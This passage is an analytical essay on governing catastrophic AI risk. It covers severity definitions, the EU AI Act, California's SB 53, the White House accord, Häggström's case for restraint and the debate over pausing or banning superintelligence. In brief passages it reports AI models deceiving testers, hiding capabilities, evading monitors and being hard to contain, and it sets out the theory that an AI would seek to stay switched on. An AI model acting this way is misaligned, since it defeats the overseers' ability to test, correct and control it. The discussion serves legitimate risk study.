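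There is also no agreed scale of severity, as three definitions of a severe or catastrophic outcome show.

| Source | Deaths or injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion |
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people | Over $1 billion |

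An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe under xAI's definition and Californian law, but not under OpenAI's definition. None of the three definitions covers harms such as discrimination, which are hard to count in deaths or dollars.

Tests are a poor guide to how a model will behave in use. A small change in a test's wording can alter the result. Testers may give a model less computing time or weaker tools than users will give it, and they usually test it alone, although people increasingly run several models together. A model might also hide what it can do, so a low score on a dangerous task does not prove that the model is harmless. Outside testers often see only the model's answers, and studies suggest they miss problems that deeper access would reveal.

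### Why use imperfect estimates?

Touzet and colleagues argue for estimating the risks anyway. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not anyone has estimated it, and a published figure lets other people see that level and object to it. Later evidence, such as incident reports, can show that a figure was wrong much more easily than it can show that a word like "moderate" was wrong.

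A risk estimate can also include its uncertainty. Suppose a company accepts a risk of up to 1% a year, and experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 5%. Even if most of the experts think the risk is below 1%, the company cannot be confident that it is within its limit. It could add safeguards until the highest estimate fell below 1%, or pay for research that would narrow the range.

People may trust the numbers too much. Like those in the Reactor Safety Study, estimates of AI risk will probably be more useful for finding weaknesses than for measuring total risk. They are good enough to show a developer which safeguard matters most, but a company should not release a model just because the calculated risk was 0.9% and the limit was 1%. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

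### The European rules

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, separately from general-purpose models. For a high-risk system, Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical limit, and in practice the company that makes the system does much of the judging. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

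The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers to the public. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

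Under the code, a developer decides in advance what level of each systemic risk it will accept. These limits must include a safety margin, because the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and users may find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. The developer must also give the regulator its reasons for going ahead and, under certain conditions, bring in independent assessors.

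This is stricter than most of the companies' own frameworks, which often have no safety margin, as Ziosi and colleagues note. But developers still choose the limit, and the code lets them state it as precisely as a range of probabilities and damages or as loosely as "moderate" or "critical".

### California and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only inside the company. Internal use matters because companies often run their most advanced models before anyone else can, and outsiders know little about how they make that decision. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

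This gives the frameworks some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that says it "may consider" stopping training at a certain test score can hardly break its word, as it could if it had promised to stop. Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most of the frameworks, and they say it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

The American federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. According to Newsday (2026), an executive order in June 2026 set up a process for officials to spend up to a month examining the most advanced models for national security risks before release, if the developer agrees. The details were not public, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) a group of advocates asked the president to publish them.

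In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord with the White House. The accord contained no dates, but the White House announced some on December 3, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
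| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline.

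The accord would still improve on many of the frameworks. Seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined scored 0% on internal audit, and most companies described no senior executive with overall responsibility for managing risk. But none of the five commitments specifies how much risk is acceptable. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules the company did not write, but if AI companies write their own minimum standards, their auditors may be able to check only whether the companies followed those standards. The auditors will also have limited independence if the company chooses and pays them and can keep their findings secret. None of the twelve frameworks contained a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

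### How aviation and nuclear power differ

In aviation, the regulator sets the standard for acceptable risk. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. British nuclear regulators likewise publish limits on the risk to the public, and an operator must satisfy them that its plant is safe enough.

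A regulator's limit does not become weaker when one company lowers its standards. A regulator can also consider the whole industry. If ten AI developers each accept an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or nearly 10%

Each company could stay within its own risk tolerance while the public faced a risk almost ten times as high. Campos and colleagues say regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set it. Companies know more about their models, but that does not entitle them to decide how much danger other people should face.

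The FAA can enforce a limit of one in a billion only because aircraft engineers understand their designs and have long records of how parts fail. If a regulator adopted a similar limit for AI now, it could not tell whether a developer had met the limit. American officials faced a milder version of this problem with nuclear power. They licensed commercial reactors for nearly thirty years, mainly by checking them against fixed design requirements, before adopting general safety goals in 1986. AI regulators could also begin with requirements they can check, such as a certain level of security for any model above a given capability, and add limits on risk as estimates improve.

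Regulators enforcing capability thresholds would need staff who can test the models themselves. When the FAA approved the 737 MAX, it had a rule against single failures that could be catastrophic, but Boeing had not classed a failure of the MCAS flight-control system as catastrophic, so the rule did not apply. An AI developer that underestimated its model's abilities could similarly avoid the requirements that a capability threshold triggers.

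## Whether possible catastrophe justifies restraint in AI

A regulator who sets a limit on the risk from AI accepts that some chance of disaster is worth taking. Some philosophers and scientists think that nobody may take such a chance with everyone's lives, at least until AI developers can show that the risk is very small. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) builds the argument from an everyday case.

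### The taxi and the bridge

You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Almost anyone would refuse, and the numbers show why. The four would save 20 minutes between them, at a cost of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 expected deaths. Anyone who agreed would be accepting one death for every

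20 / 0.04 = 500 minutes saved

or a little over eight hours.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5.

1. AI could become much better than people at gaining power, perhaps within years.
2. Unless developers learn how to give such an AI the right goals, it may pursue goals that conflict with human survival.
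3. That loss would be vastly greater than the benefit of any one product.
4. Nobody knows how likely it is, and developers have not shown that the risk is small.
5. The people exposed have not agreed to it.
6. Companies therefore act wrongly when they keep building more powerful AI as they do now.

Häggström supports the first step by arguing that evolution is unlikely to have reached the limit of intelligence, and that thinking is a kind of information processing, which a computer can do as well as a brain. The second step relies partly on the theory that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on and gather resources, and partly on experiments in which AI models have deceived the people testing them.

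The taxi example is persuasive largely because the passengers gain only five minutes. An AI model might help millions of people, so the comparison is unfair if the benefits are large enough. Häggström accepts that both the possible benefit and the possible loss are greater with AI, but he thinks the loss grows far more. He also thinks that not knowing the probability of catastrophe is a reason for more restraint. But that probability could be far below the taxi's 1% as well as above it, so not knowing it favours restraint only if the developer has the burden of proof.

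### The Trinity test

Scientists have gambled with everyone's lives before. Ahead of the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, some physicists worried that it might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely, and three of them studied it more closely. In their report, they agreed with the majority but called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

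Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The company wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and it released the model even though it said the risks needed more research.

The ignition report is dated 1946, so its last sentence can't show exactly what the people in charge had read before the test. Physicists could calculate whether fusing nitrogen would lose heat faster than it produced it. The AI case is harder because developers have no comparable theory for predicting whether a new model will try to take control, so they depend on tests.

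### Who has to show what, and to whom

Häggström argues that such tests cannot yet meet the burden of proof. No finite set of tests covers everything a model will encounter in use. Test results also mean little if the model is able and inclined to deceive its testers, so they would need to know it was honest before relying on the results. Testing also requires running the model, so if it is very good at manipulating people, the danger begins inside the company, before anyone has decided whether to release it.

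Häggström agrees with Hansson that requiring everyone's consent would stop most technology. He wants elections in which AI risk is a main issue and voters understand it, but in 2025 he saw nothing like this. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, cars or the internet. His question is fair for most of what AI does, but nobody had good reason to think that a printing press might kill everyone, and people survived the introduction of cars and could regulate them later.

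### How much risk of extinction is too much?

No one can live without some risk of starting a catastrophe. Häggström points out that a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war, so even crossing a street carries some such risk. If a new model had a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilization, nobody should worry about it. A chance of one in a million is different. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

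8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

British regulators treat a yearly risk of death of about one in a million per person as broadly acceptable. A limit on individual risk set at that level would therefore allow a project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth at once, even though its expected death toll is about 8,000.

Häggström does not consider the 8,000 deaths decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss can lead to absurd results. The best-known example is Pascal's Wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The problem gets worse if the calculation includes future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. A one in a million risk then means 10 billion expected deaths. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which include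 people on other planets or in computers, even a 1 in 10³⁰ risk can mean trillions. Häggström sees no need to count these future people, since the danger to those now alive is reason enough to act.

The puzzle about tiny probabilities matters less if the risk is not tiny. Häggström puts the risk of AI catastrophe in double-digit percentages and notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a range of 10 to 25% in 2023. These figures are personal judgements, but refusing a 10% chance of killing everyone does not require an unusual theory of probability.

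Aaronson has proposed a name for a person's own limit. Your "Faust parameter" is the highest probability of existential catastrophe you would accept so that humanity could learn the answers to its greatest questions. Aaronson wrote that his own might be as high as 2%, which is 160 million expected deaths. His reason was curiosity about matters such as the true theory of quantum gravity, the nature of consciousness and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. (A proof found with AI settled the last of these in November 2026, so at least part of the prize did not require the gamble.)

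Häggström gives a different reason for Aaronson's 2%, that AI might save us from other dangers. Aaronson does express that hope, but his definition does not include it. If humanity had a 5% chance of destroying itself by other means and AI would remove that danger, accepting a 2% risk from AI would make people safer. But accepting the same risk for the sake of knowledge risks the lives of many people who do not share Aaronson's curiosity.

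The Faust parameter is easy to confuse with another 2%, Aaronson's estimate of how likely a takeover by a hostile AI actually is. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, explains half-jokingly that he took the geometric mean of what two groups of his friends would consider sane:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

He puts the chance of a catastrophe in which AI plays some part much higher.

### Thirty-five releases

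Even someone who accepts a 2% risk should not accept it for every new model. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives 35 releases is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

Extinction is then more likely than survival. Keeping the total risk to 2% over 35 releases would mean limiting each one to about 0.06%.

However, the risks may not be independent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mentions an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected their uncertainty, which better measurements resolved. If a 2% risk from AI likewise reflects uncertainty about whether present training methods can produce a hostile AI at all, releasing many similar models adds little to the risk. But new models are usually more capable than old ones,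 so each may pose a danger that earlier ones did not.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's essay. By December 2026 the strongest public models were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, and there had been no catastrophe. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 20 major releases had each carried an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one throughout would still have been 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

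### Precaution, one release at a time

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on both the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Lawyers still disagree about the precautionary principle's legal standing. Governments with such a duty would still have to decide which projects to stop.

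Vredenburgh explains why a precautionary rule might not stop any new AI model. Each one adds very little risk and may do a lot of good, such as in medicine or public services, so an official who considers it alone should probably approve it. An official who considers all the models together might have to forbid them. The rule does not specify which view to take, the same difficulty Thoma found with small risks that add up. Judging by how politicians have handled climate change, Vredenburgh expects them to consider each model alone.

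Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that officials should also count how a decision affects later ones. As more of the economy comes to depend on AI, giving it up gets harder. Suppose the limit is 1%, and ten generations of models would each add a risk of 0.2%. Releasing the first raises the chance that the other nine will follow from 30% to 80%. The first decision then adds roughly

0.2% + (0.8 − 0.3) × 1.8% = 1.1%

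which is over the limit, although the model itself is well below it. They also argue that a growing risk must cross any limit eventually, at which point the rule requires a ban. They admit that in practice it may be hard to tell when that has happened.

Cappelen and his co-authors think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to produce a ban. Vredenburgh sees two problems with waiting for such an accident. It would have to be bad enough to change policy without being the catastrophe that the ban was meant to prevent. Also, a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using its victims as a means to help others. Cappelen and his co-authors answer that they only want governments to be ready to act on accidents that happen anyway.

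### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Some dangers might never produce a clear warning. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock brings it down.

She illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made people distrust almost everything they see, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war, although no single AI system in the story could have destroyed civilization.

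| | Decisive catastrophe | Accumulative catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | One extremely capable AI | Many AI systems, each doing limited damage |
| Course | Sudden | Slow weakening, then collapse |
| Safeguards | International monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for developing it, emergency plans | Regulators in many sectors who share data and look for combined effects |

Neither set of safeguards can replace the other. Stopping work on more powerful models would not undo the harm done by those already in use, and a banking or media regulator could do little about a sudden AI takeover. Vredenburgh suggests borrowing the stress test from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks had gradually reduced their reserves, and nothing seemed wrong until a shock exposed the weakness of the whole system. Central banks now use stress tests to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden loss. Governments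 could similarly estimate what would happen to hospitals or payment systems if the AI they depend on failed.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local problem that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast disruption spreads, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse today would be permanent.

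### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should prepare for shocks and avoid restricting AI. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity is, meaning that it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

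They also doubt that a dangerous AI could get far, because a company would not let a system make important decisions until it had proved reliable in minor ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be switched off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Engineers can also restrict a system in many other ways, such as giving it access only to what it needs and stopping it automatically if it crosses a safety limit.

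Restricting models would not prevent much misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions can increase risk. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all. Outside researchers would also find it harder to study the models. They also think that, without a record of similar events or a precise model from which to calculate the risk, governments should not restrict people's freedom based on guesses that others can reasonably reject.

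*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws a warning from the history of encryption. American officials once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and they opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

Some of the 2025 essay's claims have held up well. American output per hour was only 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which does not suggest a sudden transformation. But the essay also predicted that AI would far surpass people at only a relatively small number of real-world intellectual tasks, which now looks doubtful. AI has solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, and in November 2026 the evaluator METR reported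 that public models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimization tasks.

Slow adoption also offers little reassurance about those who can use AI without waiting for others to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the follow-up that attackers can do this. AI developers can also use their own models as soon as they have trained them. The essay treated deception by models as an engineering problem that AI would help to solve. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that in some tests recent models had evaded a monitor more often than earlier ones. A system might therefore pass the minor tests and still be dangerous.

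Recent cyberattacks partly support the case for resilience. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, but said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them, according to CyberScoop. Resilience is worth building even if Häggström is right, but it cannot help after extinction, because nobody would be left to recover. The lack of reliable probabilities is as much a problem for the claim that the risk is negligible as for the claim that it is 10%.

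Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that some of their proposals, such as encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if their predictions are wrong. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can undo such a release, so this policy should wait for better evidence.

### Hidden assumptions

Other critics think the arguments about extinction are weak in the first place. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many authors

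- treated success in games or standard tests as a sign of general intelligence;
- assumed that a machine would become conscious or form its own desires once its performance improved enough;
- gave precise dates or probabilities, which made guesses look like science; and
- hardly mentioned the chips, electricity and money that AI depends on, or the companies that own them.

Some critics share Nordmann's worry that dramatic stories about the future draw attention away from present harms. They also suggest asking whether the people telling these stories stand to gain from them, since talk of all-powerful AI can raise the value of the companies building it.

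One survey that several of the papers cited gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, while some heads of AI companies now expect it before 2030. Experts' forecasts have changed too much to be relied on, but they have mostly moved closer, which does not support relaxing precautions.

Häggström's argument avoids some of the assumptions. It requires only a very capable machine with the wrong goals. The machine need not be conscious, just as a chess program can win without feelings. The neglect of chips and electricity is a gap. Filling it would not necessarily weaken the case for restraint, because a government that wanted to stop a large training run could control the supply of both.

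The review also covers papers found in September 2024. In one of the few sceptical works it praises, the philosopher David Thorstad doubted that AI could keep improving at an accelerating rate, partly because progress in hardware was slowing. METR has since found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour of a skilled person's work in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours by November 2026. The trend may not last, but there is no sign of a slowdown so far.

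Bareis and colleagues make a stronger case about motives, but a company can gain from playing down a danger as well as from exaggerating it. In either case, someone still has to examine the argument.

### What delay would cost

Aaronson's main warning about restraint comes from nuclear power. Protesters in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were protecting the world, but by making reactors slow and expensive to build, they helped keep countries dependent on coal and gas. Delaying AI could do similar hidden harm by postponing cures.

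A rough calculation shows how large this cost might be. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, and that a pause would postpone this by a year. The pause would then cost 6 million lives. Counting only people now alive, it would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than

6 million / 8,000 million = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points

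Even if AI could prevent every death, a one-year pause would need to lower the risk of human extinction by only 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives, in expectation, as the delay would lose. Anyone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, should therefore support the pause. Someone who puts the total risk at one in a million should oppose it. If researchers learned nothing during the year, the patients AI could have saved would have died without any reduction in the risk.

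The total also obscures a conflict between individuals. A person with a terminal illness might sensibly accept a large risk for the chance of a cure, while a healthy child has much more to lose. On the ex ante view, the patient has a strong complaint against delay. But a pause need not cover all medical AI, because researchers can use specialized tools to find drugs without building a machine that surpasses people at everything.

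If a careful company stops, a careless one might also take the lead. Häggström notes that the industry grew partly out of distrust between rivals. OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI did not trust OpenAI. Each company could say that the world would be safer if it built advanced AI first, and together they created a race. Häggström says this explains their behaviour but does not excuse it.

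The worry about rivals is still a serious objection to stopping alone. If a careful company in the lead would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and a careless one 10%, the careful company makes things worse by dropping out. But on the same figures, an agreement under which both stop is better still. The same reasoning applies to countries. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a European ban would achieve little if the United States and China carried on. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, rejects their comparison of AI with earlier technologies, but concludes that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries advance.

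Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States, followed soon by binding international agreements. He thinks China's leaders are no keener than America's to destroy the world. That is probably true, but each government would need to know that the other was complying. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this is practical. Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which is hard to make, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. The most advanced training still takes huge numbers of chips, which inspectors could track more easily than knowledge. An agreement would therefore be more realistic for the largest projects than for AI in general, and would need revising as training became cheaper.

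### A conditional ban on superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No company paused. In October 2025 the institute tried a different approach with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every intellectual task. The ban would have no fixed end date, but would stay in place until there was

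- broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be developed safely and controllably; and
- strong public support.

The statement thus puts the burden of proof on developers and calls for something like the collective consent that Häggström wants. It does not restrict less ambitious AI, which answers part of the objection about lost cures.

The scientific condition would be hard to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect disagreement to continue because experts start from different views of what AI is. Evidence from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones, and nobody can safely test a superintelligence by building it first. Mathematical proof cannot yet settle the question either, even though AI can now find proofs that people had failed to find for generations. A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody has defined in mathematical terms what it would mean for an AI to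 be safe in the real world.

The condition for lifting the ban could be met, because consensus does not require certainty. Researchers might reach consensus by learning to read a model's goals from its internal workings, and by showing that their predictions hold as models become more capable. If they never reach it, the ban becomes permanent. Supporters would call this the right result for a machine that nobody knows how to control, while opponents would say that it makes humanity give up enormous benefits because of a danger that may not exist.

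Public support is easier to measure. In an American poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. That suggests the public would currently refuse. But an American majority cannot consent for people in other countries, and the statement does not specify whose agreement is needed or how large a majority is enough.

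It also does not provide a test for when a developer has begun to build superintelligence. Models already surpass nearly everyone at mathematics but still make mistakes elsewhere, and a company could always say that its next model fell short of the definition. To enforce a ban, governments would need a capability threshold some way below superintelligence and an independent body to measure it.

### The dispute inside the companies

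By late 2026, some of the people building advanced AI were debating this question. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than those they sold to the public, and tests had shown that the internal models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether future models should stay inside the companies.

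OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

The employees know the systems better than almost anyone, and many of them would presumably gain financially from a release. Their fears therefore make it harder to dismiss the concern as outsiders' speculation, though they do not prove that the models are dangerous.

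Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from criminals who would misuse it. It offers much less protection from a model that might escape or manipulate its users, as Häggström's point about testing implies and Anthropic acknowledges in its answer. It could also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else has and outsiders cannot examine. If the danger comes from the model itself, the most important decision is whether to train it, and companies still make that decision without asking the people they may be putting at risk.
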